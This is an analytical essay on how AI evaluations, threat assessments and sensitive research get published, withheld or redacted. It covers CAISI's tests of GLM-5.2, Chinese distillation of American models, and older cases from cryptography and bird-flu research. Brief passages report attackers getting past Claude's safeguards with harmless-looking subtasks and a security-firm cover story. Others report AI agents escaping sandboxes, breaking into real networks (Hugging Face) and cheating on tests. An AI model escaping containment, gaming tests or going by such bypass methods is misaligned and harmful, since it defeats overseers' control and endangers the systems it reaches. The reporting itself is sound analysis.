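CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found that it was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at the time, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but never refused to develop an attack when given no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

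The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyber and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. This finding is harsher than CAISI's, but the two needn't conflict, since CAISI also saw no refusals in attack-building tasks. The wording of a request can determine whether the model refuses it, so a single refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the requests were worded.

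For Z.ai, such assessments are free, independent advice. They show where its model lags and which safeguards fail, and CAISI disclosed that some public jailbreaks made the model's answers less detailed. American taxpayers in effect paid for part of a Chinese company's quality control. But CAISI also warned potential users of GLM-5.2, many of them American, in the same report, and most of its findings came from public tests that Z.ai could have run itself.

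Z.ai doesn't appear to have answered CAISI or SaferAI publicly, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the company did not respond when a reporter asked about earlier tests by two security companies. Z.ai reported no hacking or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, as CAISI noted, but in August it published several hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights. Foreign criticism may have contributed to this change, but the new model was also much better at hacking, so the company had reason both to advertise its abilities and to worry about them.

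The British and American institutes tried to publish their assessment of Kimi K3 early enough to be useful, posting it on July 23, 2026, ahead of Moonshot's planned release of the weights by July 27. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. It was never able to run any code it chose on the target, the most serious outcome, in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models managed this in about 20. Moonshot learned from these results that it was well behind, and defenders learned that anyone would soon be able to download a model that could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network.

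The British institute estimates that the best open models trail the closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Defenders can use this estimate to judge roughly how long they have to prepare. Chinese developers can also see from it that they are catching up, though they probably knew that from their own tests.

### What evaluators withhold

CAISI kept four of its tests private: a test of whether outsiders can hijack a model working as an agent, a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, a set of sensitive biology questions, and PortBench. It described what each one measures without publishing the items. This keeps developers from training on them and, for the biology questions, also avoids giving readers a list of dangerous questions.

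Outsiders then have to take more on trust. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between two of Anthropic's recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 had scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether that test is fair to GLM-5.2 or favours a kind of programming that American models are good at. A Chinese reader has reason to wonder, since CAISI is part of the American government. CAISI also says that its biology test measures whether the model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct, so an outsider can't tell how much real help the model offered.

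CAISI provided a partial check by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two public tests before starting its own testing, which showed that it had set the model up properly. Publishing a few retired questions would also help, because readers could judge their quality and no developer could gain by training on them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer's report on chemical and biological tests should contain, so that outsiders can judge what each test measured, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the company's decisions. Its designers drew on an earlier checklist and on shortcomings they had noticed in recent reports. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The designers tried the scoring on several existing reports to check that the wording was clear. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark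 evaluations?* (2025) then compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

There can be good reasons to withhold details of an AI evaluation. To judge a biology test, an outside expert wants to know how the testers elicited the model's best answers and what a typical question looked like, but so would a rival developer or a terrorist. Readers can't tell from a low disclosure score whether a company left details out for safety, for secrecy or through carelessness, so a company that withholds them should at least say what it withheld and why.

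Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. A foreign expert might be able to use one to confirm a model's score on a secret test, but would still need to see some of the questions to judge whether a high score means the model is dangerous.

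## What a published threat assessment gives a rival

Z.ai could learn from CAISI's test results how well its model performed, whereas a rival government learns from a threat assessment which of its actions foreigners have noticed and what they think those actions mean. This can improve mutual understanding even when the assessment is wrong, because the government still finds out how its behaviour looks from outside.

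A published threat assessment lets likely victims prepare, but it also shows attackers which of their methods the publisher has detected, so they can switch to others. Exposure may shame or frighten the attackers into stopping, or it may just make both sides more afraid of each other.

### The Pentagon's annual report on China

Congress has required an annual report on China's armed forces for 25 years. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 23, 2025), the Department of War judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

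Chinese officials can see from the Pentagon's report how closely Americans study their wording. In February 2025, an official Chinese conference on Taiwan left out a phrase about the peaceful development of relations across the strait that it had used in the previous two years. The Pentagon counted this among the signs that Beijing meant to increase the pressure, but also noted that a Chinese government office later reaffirmed peaceful unification as basic policy. Now that Beijing knows what American analysts look for, it could restore the phrase to show that it hadn't meant to sound threatening, or to hide preparations for an attack.

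The report also revealed some of what American intelligence had learned. According to Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, the report mentioned removals of Chinese generals and admirals that nobody had reported publicly. Chinese leaders may not have known that the Americans knew about these removals, and their security services could now look for the source.

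The Pentagon was friendlier in the preface, where it promised more contact with the PLA and wrote that the United States did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon says China's nuclear warhead growth slows, commits to stabilizing tensions* (2025) called the approach more conciliatory.

China's defence ministry spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, accused the Pentagon of distorting Chinese policy and hyping a threat in its report, according to Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025). A year earlier, he had similarly called the previous edition deceptive and the United States the "largest threat to global security", as Wong reported in the South China Morning Post. Such routine replies reveal little about what Chinese officials learned from the reports.

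Chinese commentators were more informative. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *How to view the contradictory narrative in the Pentagon's report* (2025), first published in the newspaper Global Times, rejects the talk of a Chinese threat but calls the emphasis on stable relations "a positive signal worthy of attention". Liang (2026), in *The season for speculation*, was less impressed, because Washington had just approved its largest-ever arms package for Taiwan. By Fearon's reasoning, Liang had the better evidence, because an arms sale, unlike a friendly preface, commits an administration to something.

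Liang also quoted a report by the Pentagon's inspector general that F-35 fighters couldn't fly half the time in 2024. The Pentagon feared this kind of exposure when it withdrew its weapons-test reports, but Liang used the figure only to argue that American power was declining.

### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American AI models. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

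Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the method Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70 per cent probability of showing a dog, 29 per cent a wolf and 1 per cent a car, the student also learns that dogs look like wolves. Customers of a commercial language model usually see only its text, so a company that wants to distil one collects its answers and trains its own model to write similar ones.

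NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 case from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models. Developers short of chips like this method because they can pay for a difficult answer once and train on it many times.

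The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the American agencies described the companies' methods in detail. The companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying data. Some of their prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to get at reasoning the provider keeps hidden. Cloud companies and resellers each see only part of this traffic, so a shared description helps them recognise it.

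The accused companies could read the same description and drop the methods it covers. This probably helped them only a little, because the agencies said the operators already switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

The agencies also advised providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, without telling the customer. Publishing this advice warned distillers to check the answers they collect. Distillers can test code by running it, but they have no such test for an essay or legal advice. Because they can't tell whether such an answer has been altered, even genuine answers become less useful as training data. The advice could therefore discourage distillation even if no provider follows it. The Next Web objects that honest customers who fall under suspicion would get worse answers and never know.

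Earlier public accusations don't seem to have stopped the practice. In February, Anthropic accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On April 23, the White House accused Chinese firms in general. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at about the same time, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The agencies said in September that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. If so, the White House's accusation didn't deter Z.ai.

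### The Chinese defence and the size of the effect

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said there was no evidence that Chinese companies relied on distillation, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Its reply to the advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), again denied the allegations and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry also accused Washington of tying the interests of a few companies to national security. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but offered to discuss the matter.

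The charge of a double standard has some force. Fudan University's analysis points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known models on the output of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic, which complains of theft, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a case over pirated books. The analysis also cites Cursor, an American company that built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weaker because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products.

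A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither Chinese nor US law clearly defines distillation, and that American companies had therefore lobbied their government rather than sued (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026).

People also disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. The agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI, and an American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason".

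If each of the 16 million exchanges held 1,000 tokens, the three companies collected 16 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the data used in a leading model's initial training. Distillation on that scale can't supply most of a model's general knowledge, but it could matter a great deal later in training, when developers need a much smaller number of excellent examples of reasoning or programming.

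The Fudan analysis adds that training on a model's answers can't transfer its internal design, and that DeepSeek developed its own methods for handling long texts efficiently. That is a good argument against treating Chinese models as mere copies, though a company can design an efficient model itself and still use another model's answers to teach it to reason.

A cleaner test would be to block distillation and see whether Chinese progress slowed. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios expects something like that slowdown, arguing that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improves. But the supply of chips and the companies' own methods are changing at the same time, so even a slowdown would be hard to attribute to the loss of distillation.

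### Company reports on state hackers

AI companies also publish assessments of the people who misuse their models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. The hackers broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model that they worked for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

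Security specialists complained that they couldn't do much with the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as hostile internet addresses, that let others check whether the same group has been in their systems. He also said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf", according to CyberScoop. A consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

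The criticism is mostly fair, because without such traces an organisation that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't tell whether it was a victim. But hackers can rent new addresses cheaply, and two months had passed since the discovery, so a list of addresses would have been useful mainly for searching old records. A partial defence published in SC Media was that the technical details were useful for working out how similar attacks might unfold, and that outside confirmation takes time.

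The hackers probably learned little from the report, since they knew they had been caught once Anthropic closed their accounts. Other groups may have gained more, because they could learn that an AI model had carried out most of a real spying operation and learn which cover story had got past its safeguards. Leaving out the addresses did nothing to prevent this existence-proof effect.

Such reports have since become routine. A catalogue of security research tags a single Anthropic report from September 2026 with 37 of its labels for tracking misuse.

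### When a company's own model is the intruder

In 2026, AI companies had to report intrusions by their own models. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete a hacking test. They first escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, through an internal software-installation tool that had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

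A rival developer can use these accounts to check its own sandboxes for the same holes. American companies benefit from this too, since a Chinese agent that escaped could just as easily break into one of them. The accounts also reveal how American laboratories contain their models and where that containment failed. This would interest a spy, but the companies can close the holes before they publish.

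Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complained that Washington and Beijing had spent that week arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the most important news was what a model had done.

Colville doubts that anyone can count on a Chinese developer to disclose a similar break-in. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, and the public first heard about the OpenAI case from Hugging Face. In China, the victim would also report to the authorities, so outsiders might never hear of the incident from either the developer or the victim.

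Chinese companies have described agents that cheated on tests and crashed internal systems, but none has reported a model that escaped a properly secured sandbox or broke into somebody else's network. Colville knows of no outside tester who has found evidence of either. There may have been no such incidents, but the companies publish so few safety results that the lack of reports is only weak evidence of that.

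Their models do try to leave their sandboxes. In September, an Alibaba team reported that, of the models it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try this to find answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but it also reported such attempts by its own Qwen3.8, which makes the finding more believable. The team didn't measure whether any attempt succeeded.

### Whether warnings feed an arms race

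Critics of threat assessments fear a spiral in which each side reads the other's warnings and builds more weapons in response. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, modelled arms races this way in the 1930s, and a simplified version of his model shows that an exaggerated warning does more damage the more strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose an assessment leads one country to believe that its rival has ten more missiles than it really has. If each country builds half a missile for every extra one it sees or imagines on the other side, the first builds five, the rival responds with two and a half, and the additions keep shrinking, for a total of ten extra missiles. If each country instead builds 0.9 of a missile for every extra one, the total is 90.

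An accurate assessment adds no such error, and a reassuring one might slow the race. Governments act on secret assessments too, so publishing one matters only if it changes something else, such as public opinion or the mood of a legislature. The Pentagon's 2025 report came too late to have much effect on that year's defence bill, which the Senate had passed six days earlier. Dylan Loh, a scholar in Singapore, nevertheless said the report paved the way for more American nuclear weapons and for the planned Golden Dome missile defence, according to NTU's *Pentagon points out China's "historic military expansion"* (2025).

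On the Chinese side, Liang wrote that American military power had made China's build-up unavoidable. That argument is about American forces, so China would have had the same reason to arm even if the Pentagon had published nothing on the subject.

The evidence on AI is similar. In June, Tang Jie of Z.ai told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He was responding to a rival's product at least as much as to any warning about it. The Fudan analysis plausibly predicts that American pressure over distillation will push developers to speed up their own innovation, but it came out in May and gives no example of a company that had changed its plans.

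Chinese developers and officials have shown a few signs of caution. Reuters reported in November that developers had asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their output. This is the best evidence that American accusations affected behaviour, though it comes from one unnamed source, and the developers may have been reacting to the threat of sanctions. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

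Disclosures about the publisher's own failures seem to have done more to encourage caution than accusations have. Zeng Yi's article for Communist Party officials drew on such disclosures to warn of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, while China officially responded to the distillation advisory with a denial and a threat. The disclosures gave Zeng better material for a concern he already had, and there is no sign yet that officials have changed policy because of his article.

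Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology*, note that the agencies published the advisory shortly before Xi's visit to the United States and claimed that distillation strengthened China's military and its cyberattacks. Trump and Xi still agreed on a regular AI dialogue that month.

### The charge of commercial motive

Companies that warn about Chinese rivals stand to gain if governments restrict those rivals. The Fudan analysis argues that American developers spend billions of dollars on training and want protection from competitors who can get similar abilities cheaply. It notes that Anthropic used its February accusation to argue for controls on chip exports to China. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic also championed the investigation behind the advisory. The agencies' agreement with the companies is therefore weaker confirmation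 than if the agencies had started from their own suspicions.

The companies on the other side have interests too. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised collection of data. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and Meta has used distillation extensively.

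A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and often only the company that sells access to a model can see who is misusing it. Outsiders can reasonably ask for evidence they can check, such as account records shown to an independent auditor. Anthropic's espionage report left out indicators that would also have helped outsiders check its claims.

The best reply to the charge that threat assessments are advertising is that companies also report their own failures. A developer that admits its model broke into someone else's network risks lawsuits and stricter regulation. The admission may still advertise the model's capabilities, and OpenAI deserves less credit for candour because Hugging Face told the public first.

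## How publication is reviewed, delayed and restricted

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much to tell the public about their models' break-ins. Other publishers of sensitive work ask an outsider to review it first, cut some details, or share those details only with people they trust. Sometimes a government forbids publication. The table lists the main measures from mildest to most severe.

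| Instrument | Who decides | What triggers it | What is lost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The author, on an agency's advice | A manuscript in a sensitive field | Time, and occasionally a passage | Authors don't submit, or a copy leaks |
| Redaction | The publisher, sometimes under a law | A detail that could help an attacker or a competitor | The means to check or repeat the work | People who need the detail can't get it, or the publisher cuts what embarrasses it |
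| Managed access | A gatekeeper | A reader's request | Scrutiny by people without credentials | The gatekeeper misjudges a reader, or an approved reader passes the material on |
| Export control | A licensing office | A transfer to foreigners | Foreign colleagues and customers | The knowledge leaves in a form the rules don't cover |
| Classification | An authorised official | Expected damage to national security | Almost all outside scrutiny | A rival steals the secret or discovers it independently |

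### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The best-known trial of voluntary review was in cryptography, the science of codes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. In the 1970s, academics began to publish serious work on cryptography. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) explains that the NSA feared that foreign governments might learn that their own codes were weak and replace them, or learn how to break American codes.

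In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, planned a symposium with papers on powerful new codes. A member who worked for the NSA, but gave only his home address, warned by letter that the speakers might be breaking the law on arms exports. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the society went ahead, and that professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure their universities' legal support. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own initiative.

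That October George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't justify the order, say how long it would last or mention any way to appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group to find a compromise. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They proposed a voluntary system instead:

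1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
2. The agency returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any cut, change or delay it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one.

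By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get out, because journals were reviewing the manuscripts at the same time as it was. Authors could also choose not to submit their papers to the agency. If half of them took part and reviewers recognised 90 per cent of the dangerous papers they received, the agency would identify only 45 per cent of all dangerous papers before publication.

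Pierce judged in 1984 that the voluntary system had failed and proposed a law to allow limited compulsory review, but Congress didn't pass one. A case from 1989 shows how little the voluntary system could achieve by then. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But an outside reviewer already had a copy and gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

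In 2026 AI put the agency in a similar position. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told officials that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

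Accounts differ on what happened next. Reuters reported in December that leading companies had paused the research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering a system of clearances and first access for such work. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them paused. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a Financial Times report, describes a request to confine the research to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), says the companies later appeared to confirm they were still running encryption tests. These accounts would be consistent if a few approved people continued the research while everyone else stopped.

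Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to publish separate findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some new codes designed to withstand quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the findings privately to several cryptographers in November. When Anthropic released the papers on November 30, a group of respected cryptographers announced that they had found no practical break of any standard in use.

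By then rumours had been circulating for days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* recounts how they developed. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells". Four days later Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew of Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted a hash of its title. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title. A title is short enough to guess, unlike the long descriptions of software flaws that Anthropic uses hashes to conceal, and Hoskinson hadn't mixed in random text to make guessing harder.

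On December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum codes. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the new American standards.

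Public announcements can still give clues when the method is withheld. On December 3 Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard. A foreign code-breaker might well start by examining P-256, whether or not the undisclosed weakness concerns it.

Wallerstein thought cryptography suited voluntary review unusually well. It had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood their work. Only a few organizations have the most powerful AI models, so the NSA can again reach most of the relevant people in the United States. But in 2026 it asked companies to stop looking for weaknesses, rather than asking to read finished papers as it had in 1981. A company that stops looking can't warn anyone about a weakness that a rival may find.

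The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser draws the same distinction in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery down, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside national borders. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement.

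Companies may also find the 2026 request harder to refuse. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to comply, so Davida's fear about voluntary systems is better founded now than in the 1980s. First access would also create a problem because the NSA also breaks codes. Like the Chinese ministry that receives early reports of software flaws, it could exploit a weakness while everyone else waited for a repair.

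### Free unless classified

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested extending voluntary review to other fields, including computer hardware, lasers and crop forecasts. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied the question. After briefings from the intelligence agencies, the panel concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

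The panel also concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken American technology enough to damage security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The panel accepted a small grey area between open and classified research. A technology fell within it only if it was developing quickly, had direct military uses or involved production techniques, offered the Soviet Union a significant military gain in the near term, and was unavailable from less careful countries.

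President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, included no grey area between unrestricted and classified research. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and contrasted it with commercial development and production. The results of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the funding agency had to classify it, and should decide before awarding the money whether classification was needed. The directive made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so export law still applied.

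The panel had better evidence of leakage through smuggling and spying than through journals. Customs officers can count smuggled machines, and counterintelligence officers can count the spies they catch, but nobody records what a Soviet engineer learned in a library. The CIA could therefore have missed a good deal of transfer through journals. However, most of that research would have needed years of further work before it had any military use, which supports the panel's conclusion. The directive warned that a more significant problem might develop as universities worked more closely with industry.

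Later critics argue that it has. In September 2025 Republicans on the House Select Committee on China identified about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry. The count shows frequent contact with such institutions, but not what they learned or whether they learned less from the publications than from the joint work. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed research security for the National Science Foundation. It recommended keeping the directive's principles and warned against new intermediate restrictions on basic research.

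The directive barely applies to the leading AI companies, because they mostly fund their own research. It neither requires them to publish anything nor limits what officials may privately ask them to withhold.

### Redaction

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the mutations and methods. It wanted the government to supply those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

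Nobody found a workable way to carry out the second half of the plan, which was to share the withheld details only with selected people. Officials tracking the virus in Asia needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain, so many people in many countries would have needed the details. No organisation existed to choose the recipients, and any of them could have passed the details on. Export rules generally exempt published research, but details that an author withholds can lose that exemption, so sending them abroad might have required licences. Fouchier had also described the work at a conference in September, before the board took up the case.

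In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. Most of those present were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the group was hardly neutral. In March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new information, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The board may have been wrong about the danger in either decision, but its original proposal failed because it removed the details before anyone had a way to deliver them to the people who needed them.

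AI companies redact for commercial reasons as well as for safety. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new leading model. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These explanations partly address the complaint that outsiders can't tell a prudent omission from a careless one, but the company decides what to remove and readers can't check its reasons. Incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests.

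Companies have also sought a say over what outside testers publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside testers should be free to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI soon said much the same. In October Reuters reported that both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5. Its two sources said the companies feared for their trade secrets, especially with reviewers who work inside the laboratories. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes the remedies under discussion, such as having staff watch the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two laboratories at once.

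Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't ask to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details, and that it lets reviewers disclose when it has made large cuts.

OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public data, according to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived. That is some reassurance, but tone and emphasis matter in a safety report because a hurried reader or a rival government may take in little else. A company also has reasons to withhold information besides keeping it from competitors, since the facts it regards as trade secrets are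 often the same facts that reveal a danger.

More than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for reviewers against retaliation. An agreement that Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in late September provides for independent reviews but doesn't clearly specify how to conduct them. Letting reviewers mark each cut in a report would be a small burden on the companies and would show readers how much was missing.

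### Managed access

Managed access means publishing the findings openly while giving sensitive data or methods only to vetted readers. It has a gatekeeper ready before publication, which the H5N1 plan lacked.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous toxin or virus. In 2023 a team led from Microsoft began to test whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this software. The team used the tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins while trying to keep the shape that makes them work, and the software missed many of the redesigned versions. The team privately told the software's suppliers and helped them improve their products. The improved software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to remain harmful. Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so it is unknown how many would have worked.

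Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published the study in *Science* in October 2025. The public paper outlines how the attack worked and reports how well the repair performed. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the sequences and some of the code. It sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they are and checks who is requesting access and why. Microsoft paid for the service to continue indefinitely. Under the arrangement, material that stops being dangerous can be released, and a successor would take over if IBBIS closes.

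This is a much better design than the board's in 2011, partly because the problem was easier. A handful of software suppliers needed the details, and they had them before anyone else knew. The paper's readers mainly lose the ability to repeat the test without permission. Vetting is the weak point, because a scientist who works for a rival's weapons programme may also hold a post at a respectable university. IBBIS also can't recall a file that an approved reader has copied.

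Armed forces have long shared doctrine in a similar way. In the US Marine Corps, trained disclosure officers decide what foreign partners may see, including unclassified manuals. The Marine Corps Gazette (2019) lists five tests for sharing: it must fit American foreign policy, fit American military aims, bring a clearly defined benefit, go no further than its purpose requires, and involve a government that is able and willing to protect the information. Before commanders in the field had such officers, some refused to share anything and others shared everything. Sharing with a rival would fail most of these tests, so under this system a rival has to rely on what the Marines release to everyone.

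With Project Glasswing, Anthropic applied managed access to a whole model, Mythos Preview. This gave well-connected defenders a head start over attackers, but also over smaller defenders without access.

### Export control

Export law treats some knowledge like weapons and requires a licence before anyone transfers it to foreigners. A conference talk in California may count as a transfer if there are foreigners in the audience. In August 1982, days before an optics meeting opened in San Diego, Pentagon officials used the threat of these rules to get more than 100 unclassified papers withdrawn.

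American law makes it hard to restrict publication much further. An internal Justice Department memorandum found that using the arms export rules to review cryptography papers before publication was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, though Pierce notes that the memorandum was not binding. Software was harder to classify as speech or product. In the 1990s, exporting the encryption program PGP on a disk required a licence but exporting a book didn't, so PGP's supporters printed its code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers.

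Dutch officials applied export controls to bird flu research, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A court upheld the requirement in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without settling whether such a paper needs a licence.

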